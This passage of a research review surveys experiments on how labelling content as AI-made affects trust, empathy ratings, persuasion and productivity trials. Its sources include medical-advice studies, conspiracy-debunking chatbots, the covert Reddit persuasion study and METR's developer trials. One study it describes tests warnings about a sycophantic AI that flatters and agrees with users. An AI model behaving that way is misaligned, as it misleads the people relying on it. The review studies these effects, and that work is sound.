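Other descriptions of algorithms have changed behaviour. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments, again with incentives, in which 1,167 people could use an algorithm for a financial or healthcare task. They used it more when a "learning" label emphasised that its predictions became more precise over time. That label gives people a reason to expect better advice, which the label "AI" does not.

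Information about accuracy can also reduce harmful reliance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell which players were lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and people weren't told, those who relied on it detected lies less accurately than they could have alone. Their accuracy recovered once the researchers revealed how good the AI was. A good AI helped people with or without this information. The researchers attribute the harm partly to people's expectations of AI.

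This experiment suggests that label experiments can miss effects of people's existing beliefs about AI. Participants arrive with beliefs that may affect their behaviour a great deal, even if replacing one word with another does not.

### Medical answers

Studies of medical advice usually compare an AI with a human professional. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them. Participants read that the answers came from a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI.

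In the first of two experiments, 1,050 people rated answers labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. The same answers scored 0.28 standard deviations lower for reliability and 0.27 lower for empathy under the AI label than under the physician label, but people found them equally easy to understand under every label. Answers scored no better under the physician-with-AI label than under the AI label.

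The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, replicated these results and added two measures. Participants were less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. As a measure of behavior rather than self-report, they could also click a button to save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. In the physician group, 19.3 percent saved it, compared with 18.5 percent in the AI group and 22.9 percent in the combined group.

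If the AI label had discouraged people from saving the link as strongly as it reduced their stated willingness, only about 12 percent of the AI group would have saved it. With 410 people in each group, a drop that large is unlikely, though a drop of five or six percentage points remains possible. Saving a link is a weak test of reliance because it takes almost no effort, and a person may do it out of curiosity without intending to follow the platform's advice.

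The penalty does not seem to have disappeared since then, even though people have gained a lot of experience with chatbots. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025, of whom 29 percent had never used generative AI. Participants read advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They rated its credibility at 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The gap between human and AI advice is about a third of a standard deviation, close to what Reis and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions in different countries.

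The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, and accurate advice that went against it scored 3.12. The label mattered less when Landrum and colleagues asked whether the patient should take the advice. On a four-point scale, the human nurse scored 3.36 and the two AI sources 3.20 and 3.22. Describing the AI as a medical specialist made no clear difference to the answers to either question. Labels for algorithms also made no clear difference to advice-taking in Leffrang and Mueller's experiments.

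These surveys probably overstate the effect of a label in everyday life. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not correctly name the source of the advice, and Reis and colleagues did the same in their second experiment, excluding 137 people. The remaining participants had all noticed the label, but many people reading health information online would not notice it.

People also trust physicians less when told that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. Their stated willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 if the description mentioned AI for administration, and to 3.15 if it mentioned AI for treatment.

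### Empathic replies

People also think less of a comforting message if they believe an AI wrote it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants in total, in which people found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them.

Believing that a reply came from an AI can cancel out the reply's real advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment that varied both who wrote a reply and who participants thought had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, these two effects offset each other, and the two kinds of reply did about equally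 well. A study that used only accurate labels would have missed both effects.

Evidence based on people's guesses about authorship is harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did little better than chance at telling AI-written advice from expert advice, and they gave higher ratings to the replies they believed experts had written. Their belief about who wrote a reply may have affected their rating, as a label would. Or they may have liked a reply first and concluded from its quality that an expert had written it.

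People's choices can go against their ratings. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine distressing events, such as the death of a father, and to choose a reply from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The replies came from the source marked on the deck. Across four studies, people preferred the human deck, but when they chose the AI deck, they rated its replies higher. The replies differed as well as the labels, so the studies don't isolate the effect of the label. People also rated only replies from the deck they had chosen, and those who chose the AI deck most often may have been the most favourable to AI.

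### Explanations that carry no information

An explanation of a system's advice may also increase trust, even if it contains no information. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with a prototype that recommended food. Participants received no explanation, a real explanation, or a "placebic" one, which had the form of a reason but no content. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations.

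The experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have produced similar averages even if the true difference was substantial. It also measured trust, not whether people made better decisions. A useful explanation should help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, which an empty explanation cannot do even if it reassures them.

### Why people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them

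Two well-known lines of research seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen a statistical model make forecasting mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it did better than a human. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This held even for predictions of romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

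Whether people reject or follow an algorithm's advice depends partly on whether they have seen it make mistakes. People who know nothing about an algorithm's record may assume it is very accurate and be disappointed when they see a mistake. Leffrang cites a 2017 experiment in a medical setting in which aversion was especially strong after an error. But the effect of an error may not last. In one of Leffrang's own experiments, 87 people made a series of forecasts. They did not reject the algorithm after a piece of bad advice, and they relied on it more as the series went on. In another, with 115 people, participants took more advice over time after a single large error than after repeated small ones. An experiment that stops after one mistake could therefore find aversion where a longer one would find appreciation.

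The task also matters. Leffrang cites evidence that aversion is weaker for objective tasks. The Chris stories fit this pattern, since people trusted software far more to schedule maintenance than to judge an employee's phone calls.

The evidence on whether the stakes matter is more limited. Landrum and colleagues compared advice about eating eggs with advice about whether to go to the emergency room for chest pain. The human nurse had about the same advantage in both cases. But participants were judging a fictional patient's situation and might respond differently to their own chest pain.

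Whether people trust an algorithm more than a human also depends on which human researchers compare it with. In Leffrang and Mueller's experiments, people preferred the algorithm's advice to a student's but not to an expert's. Neither aversion nor appreciation is necessarily a mistake. Leffrang cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms did at least as well as human experts about 94 percent of the time, so giving an algorithm's advice more weight is often sensible.

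Experience with AI may make people more selective about its advice. Leffrang and colleagues gave 542 people generative AI help with a programming task, and those who knew more about AI were less likely to follow its advice, particularly when the advice was bad. If this is true more generally, results from people who had barely used a chatbot may not apply to people who use one every day.

### Why ratings change more than behaviour

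Three of these studies varied only the description and measured both opinions and behaviour. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found large differences in trust but none in conversation length. Reis and colleagues found that people said they were less willing to follow the advice but showed nearly equal interest in the link. Leffrang and Mueller found that labels for algorithms changed people's perceptions but not how much they followed advice. In all three studies, the description affected opinions more than behaviour, but only Leffrang and Mueller measured reliance directly, and they had the smallest sample.

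One likely reason for the pattern is that people think about the source when asked to rate it, but about the problem they are trying to solve when making a decision. Another is that people can judge advice for themselves once they see it. This would explain why describing ELIZA as caring had no effect, and why the content of health advice mattered as much as the nurse's name. If so, descriptions should matter more when people cannot assess the content, as with a numerical estimate from a supposed expert, or when they have to choose a source before seeing its advice.

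Wenger and colleagues' card decks offered such a choice, and the source strongly affected behaviour. Reis and colleagues' participants also had to decide whether to save a link before trying the platform, but the AI label did not make them less likely to do so. The results may differ because Reis and colleagues' participants saw only one option, while Wenger and colleagues offered a human and an AI side by side. No experiment here has tested that explanation directly.

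## Does knowing that a message comes from an AI change how persuasive it is?

Knowing that a message comes from an AI usually doesn't change its persuasiveness much. When researchers give people the same argument and attribute it either to an AI or to a person, attitudes tend to shift by similar amounts, although one recent experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories found the human label much more persuasive. Information about what the AI is trying to do, or whose side it is on, has had a larger effect, reducing persuasion by between a quarter and a half in two large experiments.

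### How a persuasion evaluation works

A persuasion evaluation measures how far a message or conversation moves people's attitudes. Stanford Department of Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes a typical design from late 2022. Across three experiments, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy, read a short message and rated their support again, while control groups read unrelated text. The estimate is a difference between two changes:

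persuasive effect = (after − before) in the treatment group − (after − before) in the control group

Each term is a group average, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Many researchers instead compare the groups' final ratings and adjust for the initial ratings, which estimates the same effect more precisely.

The control group shows how much attitudes would have changed anyway. This matters especially in studies that admit only people with strong views, where regression to the mean can look like persuasion. But a control group does not remove the effects of what participants believe. A control participant who chats with an AI about cats and dogs knows that it is an AI, but it isn't trying to persuade them, and they have no hint of which answer the researchers hope for.

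Believing that a message comes from an AI could affect a study's result in four ways. People may discount an argument because a machine wrote it. They may credit the machine with neutrality. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) raises this possibility for arguments that people would tune out from a human. They may argue less, since they don't lose face by conceding a point to a machine. Or they may report a change of mind that they do not feel, which is a demand effect. Randomising the label can reveal the first three, but it is a poor test for demand, because participants who want to please the researchers can do so whichever label they see.

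### Policy messages

Early experiments mostly asked people to judge arguments. Palmer and Spirling (2023), in *Large language models can argue in convincing ways about politics, but humans dislike AI authors*, had online workers compare political arguments written by people and by a language model. The workers found the model's arguments at least as convincing when they didn't know who had written them, but preferred the human arguments when they did. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, especially compared with a human expert label. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice made people think its source was less competent, but they were just as willing to use the advice.

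These judgments do not establish that the label changed anyone's attitude to a policy, because a person can call an argument weak and still move toward its conclusion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled the message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave it no label.

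Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label. The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. In the studies of medical answers, by contrast, an AI label lowered ratings of the content.

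Inattention cannot explain this null result, since 94.6 percent of the AI-label group and 89.3 percent of the human-label group believed the label. A small penalty for AI remains possible, because the interval includes a loss of up to about 30 percent of the average effect. Among people who believed the labels, the AI's disadvantage was 1.82 points (p = 0.063), and older participants moved about three points less for the AI than for the human expert. Both labels claimed expertise, so the experiment did not compare a plain "AI" with a plain "person".

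### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Beliefs about the source might matter more in a conversation, where people have to decide whether to concede. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their belief with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI, so some of the change could have come from deference to a source they saw as impartial.

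Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by introducing the same kind of chatbot as either an AI or an "expert". Their 955 participants held a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. These drops did not differ significantly between the two labels.

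Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data fit a model without the label far better than a model with it. That number overstates the evidence about the label alone, because the larger model had six extra terms: the label, the chatbot's tone of voice, and every interaction between label, tone and type of belief. Spread evenly, the Bayes factor is about 9 per term, which is moderate support.

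Many people also doubted that the "expert" was human. In their comments at the end, 45 percent of that group clearly thought they had talked to a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If a third of the group believed it was an AI, the comparison between labels would capture only about two thirds of the effect of believing they had talked to a human, which could hide a modest difference but not a large one.

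Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. People with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew it was an AI. Another thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the researchers supported this story with artificial delays, spelling mistakes and sessions only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2).

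The researchers had predicted the opposite, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced the gap. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and they screened only the human-label group this way. People who doubt a cover story may also be harder to persuade. Judging by the published statistics, about 182 people remained in that group. Including the 87 doubters would shrink the gap to less than 2 points if they had not changed their minds at all, or to about 4 points if they had changed as much as the AI-label group did. The human label also came with a backstory about people learning their profession, and participants may have been kinder to a trainee than to an unspecified human.

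Ballot and colleagues suggest that source matters more for health, or that people had become more wary of chatbots since the earlier study. Participants did rate the supposed AI as a greater threat to their freedom to decide and as less neutral than the supposed human, the reverse of what the neutrality explanation predicts. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper by Goel and others in which AI-written corrections of false claims worked better under a human expert's name. The evidence is mixed on whether an AI label weakens debunking, but none of these experiments found that it helps, so deference to a neutral machine is a poor explanation for the 2024 results.

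### Removing the evidence instead of the label

Another way to measure how much beliefs about the source matter is to keep the description of the source the same and remove the arguments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this in the first of two experiments, which together had 2,193 participants. Their standard chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. A second version, instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, reduced belief by only 3.8 points, although it still told people that the theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy.

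The second version resembles a sham persuader, because its users also knew they were talking to an AI, heard that their belief was wrong and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. If beliefs about the AI and demand effects are equally strong with and without evidence, they account for at most about a third of the standard effect. Their share is probably smaller, because the 3.8 points also include the effect of the stories and any regression to the mean. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points even among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

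The assumption may be wrong, because someone who wants to please the researchers may find it easier to report a change of mind after hearing a good reason for it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply defer to an AI or say what they think the researchers want.

Costello and colleagues also examined trust, combining data from three experiments with 2,594 people. For each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, the chatbot's effect was about 2 points larger. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still changed by 10.7 points, so the effect did not require high trust. Trust was not randomised, so more trusting people may have differed in other ways.

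### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Most people who use a chatbot already know that it is an AI, so a label gives them no new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, modelled on the European Union's new disclosure rules, before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

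Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98 to 99 percent of people in every group said afterward that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The comparison is a good test of a labelling rule for chatbots, but it can't show whether believing that one is talking to an AI matters, because nearly everyone believed it.

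In the group that read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants found the conversation more manipulative and came up with more counterarguments. Some of the reduction in persuasion may be a demand effect, since people who have just read that a campaign ordered a chatbot to hide its aims may not want to admit that it persuaded them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes only right after the conversation, so it is hard to tell real resistance from reluctance to report a change.

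Costello and colleagues found a smaller and uncertain drop in persuasion when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The interval for the difference runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more, so a halving is only just within it. However, the two disclosures were quite different, because hearing that an AI will argue with you is less alarming than reading that someone has told it to conceal its purpose.

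People also find an AI less persuasive when they suspect it of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the comparison group. It fell by only 0.86 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40 percent). A milder warning without the photo reduced it by 23 percent.

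In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. This may have changed the replies they received, so the warning could have worked partly by changing the conversation itself.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flatters its users and agrees with them. Among 2,610 people, a plain AI label changed no measure of how they saw the system. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed it. Perhaps people have less reason to resist an AI that supports what they already think than one that argues against it.

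### Guessing who is on the other side

In some evaluations, people aren't told whether they are talking to an AI. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online, each against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received personal details such as the participant's age and political affiliation. The researchers told participants that their opponent might be a human or an AI, but that they should concentrate on being persuasive rather than on finding out which. They revealed the answer only at the end.

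When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in ordinary debates between humans. About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Those who debated a human did no better than chance, and 48 percent of them thought their opponent was an AI.

People who believed they were debating an AI had 37 percent higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent. This doesn't establish that the belief made them easier to persuade, because it was not randomly assigned and people gave their guesses after the debate. As with the clinicians who guessed whether advice came from an expert, the quality of the text may explain both answers, since a polished argument could persuade people and also make them suspect an AI. People who had just changed their minds might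 also decide that only an AI could have persuaded them. Salvi and colleagues warn against a causal reading for these reasons.

Statistical adjustment does not solve the problem. When the researchers added people's guesses to their model, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 fell only from 81 to 70 percent. That comparison could still be biased, because it treats people who made the same guess as alike, even though they may have had different reasons for it. For instance, someone who mistook GPT-4 for a human may have seen clumsier arguments than someone who recognised it.

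A rough calculation suggests that belief about the opponent did not produce the main result. The share of people who thought their opponent was an AI was only about 27 percentage points higher in debates with GPT-4 than in debates with humans. Even if the entire correlation between guess and agreement were causal, that difference would raise the odds of agreement by about 9 percent, far less than the observed 81 percent.

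The study's other well-known claim, that giving GPT-4 personal details made it significantly more persuasive, has not held up as well. Comparing GPT-4 with and without these details is a cleaner test than comparing it with humans, because people in both groups faced the same model under the same instructions. In an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the researchers traced the significant result to a calculation error and changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

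### Comparing AI with people and with other AI

The largest evaluation so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), mostly compares one AI with another. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 language models. They probably knew they were talking to an AI, because when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later used the study's procedures and its most effective prompt, nearly all of their participants recognised the chatbot without a label.

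Any effect of knowing that a message comes from an AI matters little for comparisons between models. If people receive the same introduction to every model, their beliefs about it start out the same on average, and the effect of those beliefs should largely cancel. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Prompts that called for facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Differences in what people expected from AI are unlikely to have caused either gap.

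Participants' beliefs about the AI can still diverge during a conversation, because a fluent model makes a better impression than a clumsy one, as GPT-3 did compared with ELIZA. But an impression created by the model's own output is arguably part of the model's effect, not a bias in the comparison.

Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are less secure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with AI systems or human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or ask them to guess. AI shifted attitudes 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

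Even without a label, participants' beliefs about whether they were talking to an AI differed between the AI and human conditions. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54, and many participants must have noticed. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, people rated it as more humanlike, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

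The researchers conclude that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. But the slower version also differed in how human it seemed, so a preference for arguments from machines could produce the same pattern. The label experiments make this unlikely. In Gallegos and colleagues' data, the most that an AI label could plausibly add over a human expert's was 0.8 points, and Ballot and colleagues found that the AI label was a disadvantage. If the same holds in these conversations, recognising the AI would have reduced its lead over the debaters or left it about the same. People's ratings of their partners also support the information explanation. The limits lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points, nearly twice the drop in how well understood they felt.

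A demand effect could still inflate the results for both AI and humans. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later and argue that inattention or a wish to please would be unlikely to last that long. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The 1.9 points are good evidence of some real change. The follow-up doesn't show whether the other 11 points were real changes of opinion that faded or answers that people never quite meant.

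The study also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Giving up money is a stronger sign of persuasion than moving a slider, but the money came from the researchers, and participants may have donated partly to please them.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

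In one experiment, participants did not know they were in a study. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been testing AI persuasion on its users. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some of their accounts claimed false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from the user's earlier posts.

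Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Users could not have awarded deltas to please the researchers, so the design avoided the demand effects that affect survey experiments. Readers' beliefs about the source could still affect the results, because they assumed that the comments came from people, sometimes people with painful experience of the subject. An AI posing as a survivor may persuade through authority that it would lack if it were honest about being an AI. The human comparison group also consisted of ordinary commenters, many of whom may have put little effort into their replies.

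The moderators objected that users had not consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that the researchers had manipulated people on sensitive personal subjects. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a copy of the forum's old discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, that they had checked every comment before posting it and that the public needed to know about the danger. Before the study, the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university issued a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish.

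Ethics aside, the experiment is weak evidence about whether people respond differently to an AI, because no group saw the same comments with an accurate label. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study shows that researchers can withhold a partner's identity from people who have agreed to take part in research, though those people still know they are being studied.

### Which claims depend on what people believe

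The label experiments are good evidence that AI persuades mainly through what it writes. They also make it unlikely that greater trust in machines explains any advantage AI has over human persuaders. Participants' expectations are even less likely to distort rankings of models or prompts, if every participant receives the same introduction.

The absolute size of the effects is much less certain. Gallegos et al. and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured change from before to after persuasion but had no control group, so their averages of 10 to 13 points include any demand effect and any change that would have happened anyway. This does not undermine their comparisons between labels, but it makes the averages poor estimates of how many points a real campaign would gain. Studies with a control conversation account for the change that would have happened anyway, but not for the demand effect.

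Predictions about persuasion outside the laboratory depend most heavily on what people believe about the source. Study participants have typically encountered an AI with no declared sponsor or strong political reputation. The experiments on hidden instructions and party bias suggest that an equally capable chatbot could lose a quarter to a half of its persuasive effect if people knew who had deployed it and why. They also suggest that an operator could avoid that loss by passing the chatbot off as human.

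## Could expectations explain what trials of AI assistance find?

Expectations probably don't explain the largest gains in trials of AI assistance, but they could explain some of the smaller ones. Their clearest effect has been on who takes part. In one trial, programmers expected so much from AI that a growing number refused to work without it, and the researchers stopped trusting the trial's data.

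### Four ways belief can bias a trial

In an open-label trial, people who receive an AI may work harder because they expect the effort to pay off, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. The sham experiments suggest that this boost is small on short tasks. For example, the students in von Felten and colleagues' experiment expected much more of a mouse with an AI label but performed no better with it. No sham experiment has measured the boost over days or weeks of work.

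Discouragement in the group without AI biases the result in the same direction. Someone who signed up hoping to use the latest model but got only a search engine may give up sooner on a hard problem.

Belief in an AI can also make people careless. Those who trust it too much may accept its mistakes, which lowers their accuracy and makes the AI look worse. In studies that measure speed, the same carelessness makes the AI look better because skipping checks saves time. If the AI is more accurate than its user, accepting all its answers may work better than second-guessing them.

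Finally, people who expect a lot from AI may refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without it, or may join but withhold the tasks they most want help with. If their expectations are right, the trial misses the largest gains and underestimates the average. Suppose AI halves the time for a fifth of tasks and saves 5 percent on the rest, for an average saving of 14 percent. If people withhold half of the tasks with the large savings, the trial will find an average saving of only 10 percent. If their expectations have nothing to do with the real gains, withholding tasks does not bias the average.

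Effort, discouragement and carelessness all change how people perform during a trial, so researchers may see signs of them in recordings or questionnaires. Refusal changes which people and tasks are in the trial, so researchers can detect it only by asking about those that are missing. These biases can also cancel out, so a result near zero doesn't mean that expectations had no effect.

### What researchers who run these trials report

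Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people with experience of human uplift studies, and 16 agreed to an interview. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven examined whether AI could help someone carry out an attack.

Expectancy effects are one of nine problems that Paskov and colleagues identified from the interviews. They rate each problem by how specific it is to language models, and put expectancy in the middle category. Other fields have dealt with it, but their standard remedies, such as blind marking, are inadequate here.

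A typical trial of AI assistance would have been too small to reliably detect a belief effect even if it had included a sham group. A trial with 110 people, split evenly between two groups, has a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but the belief effects in the sham experiments were much smaller.

One interviewee pointed out that a patient in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, but anyone in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot. The more participants believe AI helps, the more tempted they are to use it. If they use it secretly, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the AI's benefit.

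The interviews show which problems researchers run into, but not how much each one distorts results. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

The best-known trial in which results differed from expectations was run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. It paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took about two hours each.

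Developers first listed the tasks they planned to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

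log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, and the developer made it before the random draw, so the draw cannot have influenced it. Without this adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been 34 percent, because the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder.

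Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and those in machine learning 38 percent.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed, and they had little chance to discover the mistake because nobody did the same task twice.

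The developers may have thought they were faster because the work felt easier. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor.

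### Did high hopes slow the developers down?

Using AI was optional, so developers who realised that it was wasting their time could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. If they are right, expectations made the AI look worse, because developers relied on it when they would have been quicker alone. But their evidence is the developers' forecasts and later estimates, which show that developers were too optimistic but not that the more optimistic ones lost more time.

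Becker and colleagues also consider whether the study itself changed behaviour, since the developers knew they were in a trial of AI. Several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was useful. The researchers asked all the developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the result. According to a figure caption, the slowdown was greater among those who experimented or used AI as much as possible, but according to the main text, there was no clear effect. If the study encouraged overuse, the measured slowdown was larger than these developers would have experienced in ordinary work.

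Other possible distortions look less serious:

- **Reported times.** Developers recorded their own times, so optimism could have crept into the data. But on tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent by the length of the recording and 24 percent by the developers' own reports. They recorded individual tasks accurately and still misjudged the overall effect of AI.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. Those who finished everything had a slowdown of 21 percent.
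- **Secret use of AI.** The researchers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of tasks on which it was forbidden.
- **Bigger tasks.** With AI, developers wrote 47 percent more code for each hour of work they had forecast, though chance could explain this. If they had been slower because they were doing more, those who said their tasks had grown should have slowed down most. They slowed down less than the others.

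Becker and colleagues also recognise that people who rely heavily on AI may have chosen not to take part. No one raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join a similar study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

The trial is strong evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even after many hours of use. It also shows that high expectations were not enough to make these developers faster overall. But the researchers did not vary expectations, so the trial can't rule out that they had an effect. Confidence in the tools may have made the developers work a little faster, hiding some of the slowdown the tools caused. Or it may have caused the slowdown by leading them to use the tools too often.

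### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Those tools are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer ones, including agents that can carry out a whole programming task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this trial doesn't reliably show how much AI helps. They attribute this mainly to the growing number of developers who declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

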